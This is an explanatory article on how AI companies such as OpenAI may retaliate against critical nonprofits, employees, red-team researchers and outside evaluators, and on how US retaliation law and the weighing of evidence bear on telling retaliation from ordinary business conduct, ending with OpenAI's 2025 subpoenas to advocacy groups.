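# Retaliation by AI companies against critical organizations and researchers

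## Critics and what companies can do to them

An AI company retaliates when it harms a critic because of the criticism. The companies at issue develop the most capable AI models and include OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. Many of their critics work for them, used to work for them, or need their permission to study a model. A company can also harm a critic for reasons unrelated to the criticism. Any act that harms a critic, whatever the reason, is an adverse act, and showing that it was retaliation requires evidence of motive.

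In October 2026, a week after OpenAI dismissed her and two other safety researchers, Jasmine Wang wrote that the message to remaining staff was "raise concerns or work closely with outside safety groups, and you could be next". NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) also reported OpenAI's denial. The company said the three had broken its rules on sensitive information more than once, and a research leader wrote in an internal memo, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." Wang was in open dispute with OpenAI when she wrote, but others in the industry had voiced a fear of retaliation before her dismissal. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies, eleven of them from OpenAI, published a letter quoted in CryptoSlate's *OpenAI, DeepMind insiders demand AI whistleblower protections*: "Some of us reasonably fear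 various forms of retaliation."

Many of the nonprofit leaders TechCrunch contacted for *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates* (2025) asked for anonymity to spare their groups from retaliation. Their requests are decent evidence that they expected retaliation, but not that any company would have retaliated.

### Five kinds of critic

Advocacy nonprofits need the least from AI companies. They lobby for regulation or monitor how a company governs itself, which requires no contract or special permission. Some are tiny or new. Encode, which worked on California's AI safety law, had three people when Fortune (2025) wrote about it. The Midas Project, a watchdog group that Tyler Johnston founded, was less than two years old when OpenAI demanded its records.

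A group that criticizes an AI company can lose money, working time and the privacy of its dealings with allies and lawmakers. A subpoena, a legal demand for documents or testimony, puts all of these at risk. OpenAI sent subpoenas to at least seven critical nonprofits in 2025, according to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025). James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, said in The Verge's *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* (2025) that the groups would run up equally large legal bills whether they answered the subpoenas or fought them. A small group also depends on third parties who may avoid controversy. Johnston told his followers that insurance brokers refused to cover The Midas Project after the press reported its subpoena, according to Futurism.

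OpenAI's nonprofit parent, the OpenAI Foundation, also gives money to groups that might criticize the company. In December 2025 it announced $40.5 million for more than 200 nonprofits. PICO California, a community organizing network, received $450,000 even though it belongs to Eyes on OpenAI, a coalition of more than 60 organizations that has pressed the company over its charitable assets. PICO's director said in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026) that the grant carried no limits on advocacy beyond the usual rules for charities, and that PICO would stay in the coalition. Critics of a separate $2 million program for research on AI harms called it "grantwashing", arguing that small grants can give researchers a conflict of interest.

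Former staff have a more personal stake, because AI companies pay employees partly in equity. In May 2024, Vox revealed that OpenAI's exit papers contained non-disparagement clauses, which forbid signers to criticize the company. Employees who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the terms, could reportedly forfeit vested equity, meaning equity they had already earned. For some it was worth millions of dollars, according to The Drum's *AI researchers with ties to OpenAI and Google speak up* (2024), which summarized Vox's report. OpenAI then dropped the clauses and released former employees from them, except where the obligation was mutual. Anthropic also removed such terms from its standard agreements, according to AIWI, which supports whistleblowers in the AI industry.

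Former staff may also want another job in a small field. The later careers of two people who signed the 2024 letter are a little reassuring. AIWI lists William Saunders and Daniel Ziegler, both formerly of OpenAI, as working at Anthropic, so a critic of one company can evidently find work at a rival. It is harder to tell from two careers whether the same person could return to the first company or find work with one of its partners.

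Current employees can lose more at once than any other critics. If they are fired, they lose their salary, their unvested equity, and the access to the company's internal work that made their criticism worth hearing. The law covers only some of what they might want to report. The signatories of the 2024 letter wrote that ordinary whistleblower protections "focus on illegal activity", whereas many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. OpenAI's written policy, published in 2024, prohibits retaliation against employees who raise issues, but the company itself applies it.

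The Signals Network, a group that supports whistleblowers, says on AIWI's site that many insiders choose anonymity because they fear retaliation, and it advises even anonymous sources to see a lawyer early. Others dissent openly, including more than a thousand staff members of the top AI companies who signed a public letter in July 2026 calling for slower development of the most advanced systems. Signing a letter with a thousand others is safer than making a personal accusation, though, and some of the companies' own executives also favored slowing down.

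Independent researchers with ordinary customer accounts do much of their work by red teaming, which means testing a model by trying to make it fail or misbehave. A model's terms of service may forbid this, and the company can close the account. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, a talk to other safety researchers, Longpre (2024) distinguished people with connections at the leading laboratories from everyone else. Longpre said that those without connections feared losing their accounts, which had already happened at many companies, and that some worried about their chances of a job there.

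Companies have formal programs for researchers but choose whom to admit. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* describes how researchers must either wait for approval from a program that may not respond or go ahead and risk losing their accounts. It proposes a safe harbor, a promise by companies not to sue or suspend researchers who follow agreed rules, such as disclosing flaws to the company first and not harming other users. About 350 researchers signed an open letter in support. OpenAI widened its protections in response to an early draft, and Cohere, a Canadian developer, already allowed some stress testing, though the scope of both promises remained partly unclear.

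Outside evaluators with negotiated access, such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, depend on the companies most heavily. They assess whether models are dangerous and whether a developer's safeguards work. An ordinary account is of limited use to them. They want unreleased models, training records, conversations with staff, and the raw chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers. Only the developer can provide these. Turner, Scorah and Koch (2026) object in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that under a voluntary system a company "shares only what it wants and hides the rest".

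Evaluators' access varies from one agreement to the next. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had started to give a METR team "employee-like access" and that METR would publish its risk assessments. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same kind of access in September 2026, but the program that followed in November gave less to its participants, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and the interpretability company Goodfire. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that Apollo's team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company has not approved in advance. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such work, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to more employees.

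Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* (2026) details one of these bargains. For six weeks, Transluce's staff may examine selected models and internal tests. OpenAI approves the staff beforehand and decides on any request for further access. It sees the report before release and can ask for the removal of non-public information, and Transluce may publish nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally. In return, Transluce keeps editorial control, can tell the public which requests OpenAI refused, and can take disputes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce accepts no payment. Apollo has a similar right to explain its limits, and *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes terms that bar OpenAI from requesting a redaction simply because a finding is unfavorable.

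These safeguards protect a report once the work is under way, but they do less to protect the next one. Transluce and OpenAI intend to do a fuller assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details, so OpenAI could drop an unwelcome evaluator by letting the pilot end, without revoking anything.

METR has been unusually frank about how this dependence affects its judgment. Donations fund METR, but AI companies have given it access and model usage. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined the risk of AI agents running out of control inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. None of the four had a right to approve the public report, which METR considered an improvement on earlier arrangements, but each could leave the exercise silently before approving the use of its private information. METR wrote that its work "relies on developing and maintaining strong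 working relationships with companies", and that this affected both the option to leave silently and how readily it contested redactions. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment.

METR stood by its conclusions and did not say that it expected punishment, so its account falls short of reporting a chilling effect, in which people say less because they expect to be harmed for speaking. But people may leave out the same thing from tact toward a partner or from fear of one, and a reader of the finished report would struggle to tell which was the reason.

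### The means of harm

A company has seven main ways to make a critic worse off. All of them also have ordinary uses. For example, companies defend lawsuits, guard secrets and enforce their terms of service against people who have never criticized them.

| Means | What the critic can lose | Critics most at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Subpoena | Legal fees, working time, private communications | Advocacy nonprofits |
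| Exit contract | Vested equity, or the freedom to speak | Former staff |
| Dismissal | Pay, future equity, inside knowledge | Current staff |
| Account suspension | Use of the model under study | Independent researchers |
| Withdrawn access | Early or deeper access to models and records | Outside evaluators |
| Lawsuit or formal complaint | Defense costs, even after a win | Any critic |
| Political spending | Elections and votes on regulation | Advocacy nonprofits and allied politicians |

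Companies can use political spending to defeat a critic's bill or candidate without dealing with the critic directly. The main vehicle for such spending in the United States is the super PAC, a committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it does not give the money to candidates. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes super PACs with Silicon Valley backing that seek to minimize restrictions on the AI industry.

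### OpenAI's structure and SB 53

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, with Elon Musk among its founders and early donors. The nonprofit later owned and governed a for-profit business, and in November 2023 its board fired Altman, who soon returned. Investors balked at this arrangement, according to *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General*, and in 2024 the company began planning to remove the nonprofit's control and become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. Musk sued to stop the plan, and former employees, Nobel laureates and dozens of California nonprofits also objected. Fortune reported that the plan needed the consent of the attorneys general of California, who oversees the use of charitable assets in the state, and Delaware, where the nonprofit is incorporated. Both approved a revised structure with conditions in October 2025, and OpenAI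 completed the restructuring that month. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, kept formal control of the business and a 26 percent stake in it. But the two boards share all but one member, and critics doubt that the foundation can act independently. Musk's suit continued after the restructuring, and as of January 2026 he was seeking $134 billion in damages. OpenAI issued its subpoenas to nonprofits as part of this case.

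Several of the same nonprofits were also involved in a dispute over SB 53, a 2025 California law that requires developers of the most capable AI models to publish how they manage severe risks. Encode supported the law and criticized OpenAI's restructuring. The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas* reports that OpenAI's demands to an Encode lawyer covered his communications about the law.

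## Telling retaliation from ordinary business conduct

A researcher who loses an account usually has to guess the company's reason. Retaliation requires criticism, an adverse act, and a causal link between them. The EEOC, the federal agency that enforces the law against job discrimination, uses nearly the same elements for workplace retaliation claims, but requires "protected activity" instead of criticism. This makes the legal definition narrower, because federal law protects particular kinds of speech, such as opposing discrimination at work, and much criticism of AI companies falls outside them. A company can therefore retaliate against a critic without breaking any law.

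Most disputes are about whether the criticism caused the company's action. One way to test this is to ask whether the company would have done the same thing at the same time if the critic had kept quiet and everything else had stayed the same. If so, it did not retaliate, however much it resented the criticism.

### Threats, side effects, rules and rivals

A company that warns its contractors that anyone who criticizes it in public will get no more work is not yet retaliating if no one has spoken. It retaliates the first time it carries the warning out, though the warning may silence more people than a punishment would because it reaches everyone at once. A threat against someone who has already spoken is itself an adverse act. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which protects employees who report fraud at publicly traded companies, lists "threaten" among the forbidden responses (*Murray v.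 UBS Securities, LLC*, 2024, on Justia). The EEOC's guidance on retaliation likewise includes an example about threats to report a worker's immigration status.

Some burdens fall on critics by accident. A company that ends free accounts to save money will hurt academics, who may include many of its critics. If it would have closed the same accounts anyway, the criticism played no part, though the policy might still be unfair. US law sometimes forbids burdens of this kind without calling them retaliation. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court ruled against hiring tests that looked neutral but kept out many Black applicants who could have done the job. Two years later, in *McDonnell Douglas Corp. v. Green* (1973), the Court distinguished those tests from an employer's decision to reject one man for what he had done to it.

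In McDonnell Douglas Corp. v. Green (1973), the US Supreme Court held that a company could refuse to rehire a man who had helped block the roads to its plant during a protest, but only if it would treat people of any race the same way. Critics of an AI company are in a similar position. They must still follow its terms of service, and a company that closes a critic's account for a violation is enforcing its rules evenly if it also closes supporters' accounts for the same violation.

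Retaliation is harder to identify between competitors, because AI companies criticize each other all the time and also have business reasons to act against each other. If a developer cuts off a competitor's access to its models a week after the competitor's chief executive attacks its safety record, either retaliation or competition could explain the decision. If the developer also cut off competitors that had not criticized it, it was probably protecting its business. A developer has no competitive reason to act against a nonprofit that sells nothing, unless the nonprofit is working for a competitor.

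### How US courts handle the causal link

Judges have spent decades developing rules for proving why an employer acted. Those rules do not cover most critics of AI companies, and even employees are protected only if a whistleblower statute covers what they reported. But the reasoning behind the rules is useful well beyond employment.

Green, the plaintiff in *McDonnell Douglas*, was a Black mechanic and civil rights activist whom the aircraft maker laid off in 1964 during a general round of layoffs. He protested that his layoff and the company's hiring practices were racially motivated. In a protest called the "stall-in", he and other demonstrators stopped their cars on the main roads to the plant at the morning shift change, and he pleaded guilty to obstructing traffic. When the company advertised for mechanics in 1965, Green applied. The company rejected him, citing the stall-in and a later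 protest at which someone had chained an office door shut.

The Court set out three steps. Green first had to raise a suspicion by showing that he belonged to a racial minority, that he was qualified, that the company rejected him, and that it went on looking for people with his qualifications. The company then had to state a legitimate reason for rejecting him, and the stall-in was good enough. Finally, Green was entitled to a fair chance to prove that this reason was a pretext and not the real one. The Court thought it would be "especially relevant" if white employees had done something comparably serious to the company and kept their jobs. It also mentioned how the company had treated Green when he worked there, how it had reacted to his lawful activism, and its general record on minority employment, but cautioned that general statistics might not decide an individual case.

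Green's remaining claim was about race, since the lower courts had already held that unlawful protest was not a protected activity. Courts have since applied the same steps to retaliation claims. *Sixth Circuit Reaffirms Temporal Proximity Rule in Discrimination Cases* (2025), by the law firm KJK, describes a recent one by an employee who had reported an injury. The steps are useful because the employer must commit to a reason, which the other side can then check.

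The Supreme Court held by five votes to four that employees who claim retaliation under Title VII, the part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 that covers employment, must prove "but-for causation", according to SCOTUSblog's *University of Texas Southwestern Medical Center v. Nassar* (2013). They must show that the employer would not have acted without the protected activity, though the activity need not be the only cause. Discrimination by race or sex is easier to prove, because an employee can win some remedies by showing that bias was one motive among several, according to the headnotes to the Court's decision.

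Justice Ginsburg objected in dissent that the but-for test requires courts to decide what would have happened "had the employer's thoughts been different", as the Federalist Society's *University of Texas Southwestern Medical Center v. Nassar* (2013) puts it. Pathman, in *Protecting Title VII's Antiretaliation Provision*, adds that the test leaves employees with limited information to analyze an employer's mixture of motives. Both objections are fair, but they mostly concern who should lose when the evidence is inconclusive. It is hard to see how anyone could define "because of" without comparing what happened with what would have happened if the critic had stayed silent.

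Sarbanes-Oxley puts more of that risk on the employer. Trevor Murray, a research strategist at the bank UBS, told a supervisor that two leaders of the trading desk were pressing him to slant reports that he had to certify as his own views. UBS fired him about a month after his second complaint, despite a recent strong performance review. Under the statute, Murray had to show that his complaints were a "contributing factor" in the dismissal. UBS then had to show, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have fired him anyway. A jury awarded him $903,300. In 2024 the Supreme Court unanimously held that Murray did not also have to prove "retaliatory intent", meaning something like animosity. According to the official summary on Justia, the employer's defense depends on whether it would have done the same to an otherwise identical employee who had not engaged in the protected activity.

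So a manager can retaliate without malice, for example by calmly deciding that a critic has become a nuisance and dismissing the critic for it.

Murray still lost the verdict because a divided Second Circuit held in *Murray v. UBS Sec., LLC* (2025) that the trial judge had defined a contributing factor too loosely, as anything that "tended to affect in any way" the decision. The court required the complaints to have actually helped cause the dismissal. It gave the example of a company that, worried about a lawsuit, consults its lawyers before dismissing a whistleblower. The whistleblowing affected the process but may not have been a reason for the dismissal. According to Murray's petition in *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2025), eight other circuits had adopted the looser definition. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in November 2025, as SCOTUSblog's *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC*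 (2025) records, leaving the disagreement unresolved.

The two standards can produce opposite results from the same facts. Suppose the evidence shows that a complaint played some part in a dismissal, but a jury finds it equally likely that the employer would or would not have dismissed the person anyway. The employee would lose under *Nassar* but win under Sarbanes-Oxley. Readers of a news story do not have to decide for either side and can leave the question open.

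Courts also have to decide how much harm counts as retaliation. Sheila White was the only woman in her department at a Tennessee rail yard. After she complained about her supervisor's remarks about women, the railway moved her from driving a forklift to harder and dirtier work on the track. It later suspended her without pay for alleged insubordination, then cleared her after 37 days and reinstated her with back pay. In *Burlington Northern & Santa Fe Railway Co. v. White* (2006), the Supreme Court asked whether acts like these might well have "dissuaded a reasonable worker" from complaining about discrimination. It upheld the jury's verdict for White on both the reassignment and the suspension. Back pay did not cancel the harm, because White and her family had gone without income, not knowing whether it would resume.

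The test excludes petty slights, but the same act can be petty for one person and serious for another. The Court wrote that a supervisor's leaving an employee out of lunch is normally trivial, but leaving the employee out of a weekly training lunch that helps people advance might deter a complaint. The harm can also happen outside the workplace. The Court cited an employer that filed false criminal charges against a former employee who had complained. For critics of AI companies, this suggests asking what an act would do to a reasonable person with the critic's resources, since a legal bill that is minor for a large newspaper could take a three-person nonprofit months to deal with. The test measures only how serious an act is and not the motive behind it, which the railway was no longer disputing by the time the case reached the Supreme Court.

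### Why the First Amendment does not help

Critics who lose access to a company's product sometimes say that the company has violated their freedom of speech. But the First Amendment restrains the government, not private companies, even when a company punishes someone for speaking. The Supreme Court applied this rule to similar facts in *Manhattan Community Access Corp. v. Halleck* (2019). Two producers had made a film about a nonprofit's alleged neglect of East Harlem. The nonprofit, which ran Manhattan's public access television channels, broadcast the film but later suspended both producers from all its services. They sued, claiming that it had suspended them because of the film.

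The Court accepted their account as true for the purpose of the appeal and still ruled against them. A private body can count as part of the government in a few circumstances, such as when it performs a function that only governments have traditionally performed. Hosting other people's speech is not one of those functions, and a government contract or heavy regulation doesn't change that. The Court left open whether the nonprofit had broken state law or a contract. State law and contract claims are also more promising for a critic of an AI company, as are the anti-SLAPP laws that some states have passed against lawsuits meant to silence a speaker.

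### Six indicators

Outsiders seldom see a company deciding what to do about a critic, so they have to rely on indicators, all of which can mislead.

Timing is the sign people notice first. If a company acts within days of a critical article, the article may have prompted it, and courts treat a short gap as some evidence of causation. In *Clark County School District v. Breeden* (2001), quoted in KMM's *Employment Discrimination* (2001), the Supreme Court wrote that when timing is the only evidence, it must be "very close", and that a gap of 20 months suggested no causation. *4th Circuit Gives Clarity on Temporal Proximity Arguments in Retaliation Claims*, by the law firm Farella Braun + Martel, reports that an appeals court has since found six months too long. California is more generous to employees. If the adverse act comes within 90 days, the state presumes retaliation unless the employer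 rebuts it.

When a company acts against a critic soon after the criticism, the timing may be a coincidence. An employee who expects to be fired can also complain first to make the dismissal look like retaliation. Or the employer may already have been considering the action, and *Breeden* treats going ahead with it in that case as no evidence at all of causation. Seyfarth's *2026 Developments In Equal Pay Litigation* (2026) describes an instructor whose college began the investigation that ended her job less than three weeks after she complained about pay. She lost her case because there was an obvious lawful explanation. According to *Timing Isn't Everything*, an article in the SMU Law Review, several courts since *Nassar* have stopped accepting close timing even as initial proof. A long gap is only weak evidence against retaliation, since a company can wait until a contract comes up for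 renewal. Comparing how the company treated the critic before and after the criticism can help. If it was just as harsh before, the criticism probably made no difference.

Comparators, people in the same position who did not criticize the company, are better evidence when they exist. A company that bans a critic for something it tolerates in everyone else needs to explain the difference. But few people are in quite the same position. A user who did not criticize the company may have broken the rule less often, or the company may never have noticed. The company also holds most of the records, so a critic's failure to find a comparator is very little evidence either way.

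A stated reason also implies limits on what the company needs to do. If it says that it suspended a researcher's account to stop a security risk, one would expect it to block the risky activity and perhaps ask how the researcher found the flaw, but not to ask for the draft of the researcher's next article. When a company does more than its stated reason requires, that reason cannot be the whole explanation. Retaliation might explain the rest, but so might a cautious lawyer, a standard form or carelessness. If the company's actions do fit its stated reason, that is only weak evidence of innocence, because a company looking for a pretext will choose one that fits.

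A decision also cannot be retaliation if nobody involved in it had heard of the criticism. In the case KJK describes, the employer had decided on the dismissal before it learned of the new injury, and the employee's argument from timing failed. In a large company, it is not always obvious whose knowledge counts. The jurors in Murray's trial asked the judge whether "UBS" meant the person who made the final decision or also the people who contributed to it, and whether it was enough for someone to have thought "I'm not fighting for him." The judge told them to consider whether anyone who knew of the complaints had affected the decision because of them. An executive who has never read the critic's work can still approve a dismissal that a resentful subordinate proposed. Knowledge of the criticism proves little about motive by itself, especially when the critic is famous and everyone at the company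 has read the criticism.

Proportion concerns how severe the company's act was, whereas fit concerns what it covered. A permanent ban for a first minor violation suggests that the company had a motive besides the violation. In *McDonnell Douglas*, blocking a plant's roads at rush hour was serious enough to make it easier to believe that the company had rejected Green for that reason. But some companies are harsh with everybody, so outsiders need to know a company's usual penalty to judge whether a particular one is unusual. They also tend to underestimate harms they cannot see, such as the damage from a leak.

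A company's response to a challenge is some evidence of its motive. A company that produces a dated record of its reasons, lets an independent person review the decision, or narrows an excessive demand is acting as if it made an honest mistake or no mistake. Reasons that change from one week to the next suggest that the first was not the real one. This evidence comes late, though, and publicity can distort it. A company may back down because it was wrong or because it was embarrassed, and it may refuse to comment because its lawyers told it to. White's employer corrected its decision and repaid her, but only after she had gone 37 days without pay following a disagreement about which truck she should ride in.

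### Weighing the indicators together

Arithmetic can show how much a piece of evidence should change the estimated chance of retaliation. Suppose a hypothetical company closes a critic's account for breaking a rule, and an observer initially puts the chance of retaliation at 20 percent, or odds of 1 to 4. The observer then learns that several users who had not criticized the company broke the same rule and received only warnings. If this unequal treatment is three times as likely when the company is retaliating as when it is not, multiplying the odds by three gives 3 to 4, a probability of 3 in 7, or about 43 percent.

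In a hypothetical set of 100 such closures, 20 are retaliation and 80 are not. If unequal treatment turns up in 60 percent of the first group and 20 percent of the second, it appears in 12 retaliatory cases and 16 innocent ones. Retaliation then accounts for 12 of the 28 cases, again about 43 percent. An innocent explanation is still slightly more likely, even though unequal treatment is three times as common in retaliatory closures.

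The result depends heavily on the starting figure. With the same evidence, an observer who began at 5 percent would end at about 14 percent, and one who began at 50 percent would end at 75 percent. No one has a reliable count of how often AI companies' adverse acts against critics are retaliation, so two sensible people can agree on every fact of a case and still disagree about whether it was retaliation. Some evidence, such as a bare denial, should change neither person's estimate. Companies deny retaliation whether or not they are guilty, so a denial has a ratio close to one.

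The observer should multiply the odds again only when a further indicator adds new information. Suppose the observer also notices that the closure was disproportionate, and gives this a factor of three as well. The odds rise to 9 to 4, or about 69 percent. But if the closure looks disproportionate only because the silent users got warnings, the observer has counted the same fact twice. All 28 remaining cases have this feature, so it does not help distinguish the 12 from the 16, and the probability is still 43 percent.

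Indicators usually overlap only partly. Suppose the observer finds that the company's rules recommend a warning for this kind of violation, and that such a clause exists in 9 of the 12 retaliatory cases and 8 of the 16 innocent ones. Retaliation then accounts for 9 of the remaining 17 cases, or about 53 percent. The second factor is 1.5, the ratio of 9/12 to 8/16, because it must measure how much the clause favors retaliation among cases that already show the first indicator. Timing and knowledge overlap in a similar way, since a company that responds to an article within a day has almost certainly read it.

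Close timing is also weaker evidence of retaliation in publicized cases than it would be in a random sample. Critics and journalists publicize the cases that look suspicious, and a closure two days after an article is far more likely to make the news than one two years after. Close timing is therefore common among publicized cases, whatever the reason for the closure.

### Two hard cases

Imagine an engineer at an AI company who claims a private holiday as a business expense and, in the same month, tells a newspaper that the company rushes its safety tests. The company dismisses her. One manager wanted her gone because of the expenses and another because of the interview.

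If the company has dismissed everyone else who did this with their expenses, it would have dismissed the engineer even without the interview. The second manager's bad motive then made no difference, and the dismissal was not retaliation. If her colleagues got written warnings, the company was entitled to warn her, but it retaliated by dismissing her because of the interview. A company's legitimate reason for acting must therefore account for what it actually did, including how severe the action was and when it came. If nobody at the company has done this before, outsiders may never find out whether the dismissal was retaliation. Assuming that a statute protected the interview, the engineer's chances in court would then depend heavily on which standard of causation applied.

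In the other case, a company's terms forbid users to query its model with automated scripts. Thousands of people do it anyway, and the company ignores them. A researcher then publishes a widely read study of the model's failures, with a methods section that describes using such a script, and the company suspends the researcher's account the next day.

When a company suspends a researcher who used a prohibited script for a critical study, the suspension looks bad, but publication also alerted the company to a violation it might never have noticed. The thousands of users who run such scripts without publishing are poor comparators, because the company may not know what they are doing. A better comparator is someone who used the same kind of script for an equally prominent study that made the model look good. If the company would have suspended that person too, it was responding to visibility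 and enforcing evenly a rule it had been slow to apply. If it would have shared the flattering study and left the account alone, it suspended the critic for the criticism and used the rule as a pretext.

The company could make this comparison harder to interpret by suspending a few hundred other users the following week. It might be applying its rules evenly, though late, or it might be trying to make the original suspension look routine. The dates on its internal messages would be better evidence of its motive than the number of accounts it closed.

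## OpenAI's subpoenas to nonprofits

OpenAI sent its 2025 subpoenas as a party to Musk's lawsuit, so the claims in that case limited what it could ask for. Musk claimed that OpenAI had betrayed the charitable purpose for which he gave it money. OpenAI countersued in April 2025, alleging that he had tried to harm the company in the press, on social media and in court, and by making "a sham bid for OpenAI's assets". The bid was his unsolicited $97.4 billion offer in February 2025. In August, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers ruled that Musk must face these counterclaims, according to StratNews Global's *Musk Discussed OpenAI Deal With Zuckerberg, Meta Declined*.

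The counterclaims gave OpenAI a reason to seek evidence from others besides Musk, because it believed he was attacking it partly through other people. Its web page *The truth about Elon Musk and OpenAI* refers to a smear campaign by Musk "and his intermediaries", and to evidence that he coordinated with Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta. A small watchdog founded in 2024 would know nothing about what OpenAI promised its donors in 2015, but if it was one of those intermediaries, its emails with Musk would be evidence for the counterclaims.

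Michael Page, a former litigator and former OpenAI employee, criticized the subpoenas and had worked with several recipients on an open letter against the restructuring. He still wrote that OpenAI had a right to information from outsiders about Musk's alleged harassment, provided that its requests were narrow and well founded. *OpenAI #15* (Mowshowitz, 2025) reproduces his posts and many other public statements in the dispute.

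### How a non-party subpoena works

The nonprofits were non-parties, meaning they were neither suing nor being sued. During discovery, the evidence-gathering stage of a US lawsuit, the parties can demand documents and testimony from outsiders as well as from each other. Rules 26 and 45 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure govern these demands.

A lawyer for one of the parties can sign a subpoena and issue it in the court's name without a judge's approval, though the lawyer must first notify the other parties if it demands documents. Any adult who is not a party to the case can deliver it. Someone served by a sheriff's deputy may reasonably mistake the papers for a judge's order, even though the lawyers who wrote them may be the only people who have read them. A court can still hold a recipient in contempt for disobeying a subpoena without an adequate excuse.

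Under Rule 26, a party can request only material that is relevant to a claim or defense and proportional to the needs of the case. Proportionality depends on how much is at stake, how important the evidence is, who else has it, what resources each side has, and whether the burden of producing it outweighs the likely benefit. A dispute over billions of dollars can justify a large search, but not for evidence of marginal use. Rule 45 also requires the lawyers issuing a subpoena to take reasonable steps to spare the recipient undue burden or expense. If they don't, a court can make them pay the recipient's lost earnings and legal fees.

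A recipient can object to a demand for documents by writing to the lawyers who sent it within 14 days, or sooner if the documents are due earlier. It can then withhold whatever it objected to unless a judge orders otherwise. The party that wants the documents can negotiate a smaller request, drop the matter, or ask a judge to order production by filing a motion to compel. A judge who grants the motion must protect a recipient that isn't a party to the case from significant expense.

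The recipient can also go to court first by filing a motion to quash, which asks a judge to cancel or narrow the subpoena. The judge must do so if compliance would expose privileged material or impose an undue burden, but has broad discretion to decide what counts as undue. *Order on Motion to Quash* (2026), a federal court order in an unrelated dispute over administrative summonses, cites Ninth Circuit decisions that give trial judges wide latitude over both kinds of motion. The Ninth Circuit is the federal appeals court for California and other western states.

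OpenAI's subpoena to Meta in the same lawsuit shows how a contested subpoena usually proceeds. OpenAI subpoenaed Meta in June 2025 for documents about Musk's bid, Meta objected in July, and in August OpenAI asked the court to make Meta produce them, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI lawyers question Meta's role in Elon Musk's $97B takeover bid* (2025). Meta replied that OpenAI should get the documents from Musk and his AI company, xAI. StratNews Global reported that Meta also called its own communications about OpenAI's restructuring irrelevant "even as narrowed", so OpenAI had evidently narrowed its request after Meta objected.

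Advocacy groups also have a defense that Meta would have struggled to use. The First Amendment limits what courts can force a group to disclose about its members and their private discussions, although it does not restrain OpenAI itself.

The Supreme Court established this protection in *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958). A state court had ordered the NAACP, the civil rights organization, to hand over the names and addresses of its Alabama members, and fined it when it refused. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed. Members whose names had come out in the past had lost jobs and faced threats, and the justices reasoned that people would leave or avoid joining if the state could obtain the list.

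The Ninth Circuit applied the principle to discovery between private litigants in *Perry v. Schwarzenegger* (2010). Two same-sex couples challenging Proposition 8, the ballot measure that had banned same-sex marriage in California, demanded internal messages from the campaign behind it. Under the court's test, a group resisting disclosure must first show that it would probably discourage people from taking part. One organizer's sworn statement that he would communicate very differently in future was enough. The party seeking the material must then show that it is highly relevant (a stricter standard than Rule 26 sets), that the request is carefully tailored, and that the information is not available elsewhere. The couples did not meet this second requirement.

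*Perry* would not have covered everything OpenAI wanted, because the court protected only private messages among the people who shaped the campaign's strategy. A nonprofit's emails to a legislator are harder to fit within that limit, though the nonprofit could still object that they were irrelevant or too burdensome to collect. A dispute over a subpoena also normally begins in the district where the recipient must comply, and Tyler Johnston of The Midas Project lived in Oklahoma, where the Ninth Circuit's decision in *Perry* is not binding.

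### Whom OpenAI subpoenaed

*OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* (Krietzberg, 2025) reports that Nathan Calvin, the general counsel of Encode, received two subpoenas from OpenAI in early August 2025, one addressed to Encode and the other to him personally. Calvin said that the first went to Encode's corporate address and that a sheriff's deputy brought the second to his home as he and his wife were sitting down to dinner. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later said of the visit that OpenAI's outside law firm had used its standard vendor, that deputies often work part-time delivering legal papers, and that someone had called Calvin beforehand to arrange a time.

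On the evening of August 19, Johnston's roommate texted him that a man was knocking on their door with legal documents. Johnston was away in California, and two 15-page subpoenas eventually reached him by email, one for him and one for The Midas Project, where he was the only employee. Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on large-scale risks from AI, also received a personal subpoena that month. The institute received its own on October 2.

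A personal subpoena covers the individual's own messages as well as the employer's files. The individual must respond or risk being held in contempt, even if the employer has its own lawyer.

The San Francisco Standard broke the story in September. It reported that at least two AI governance groups besides Encode had received similar demands, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Gets Conspiracy-Brained, Sues Nonprofits*. OpenAI had not sued the groups, despite that headline. The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions* reports that Ann O'Leary, a lawyer for OpenAI, said the aim was transparency about who funded the groups and whether their backers held stakes in OpenAI's competitors.

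Calvin held back most of his account while SB 53 was under negotiation. He told Goldman (2025), in *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California's AI safety law...*, that he had not wanted a fight between Encode and OpenAI to overshadow the bill's merits. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill at the end of September. On October 10, Calvin published a widely read thread accusing OpenAI of using the Musk case as a pretext to intimidate critics, and Johnston added his own story. Kwon replied the same day, calling subpoenas a routine part of litigation. By October 20, seven nonprofits had disclosed receiving subpoenas.

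| Recipient | When OpenAI served it | Role in the Musk case | Criticism of OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
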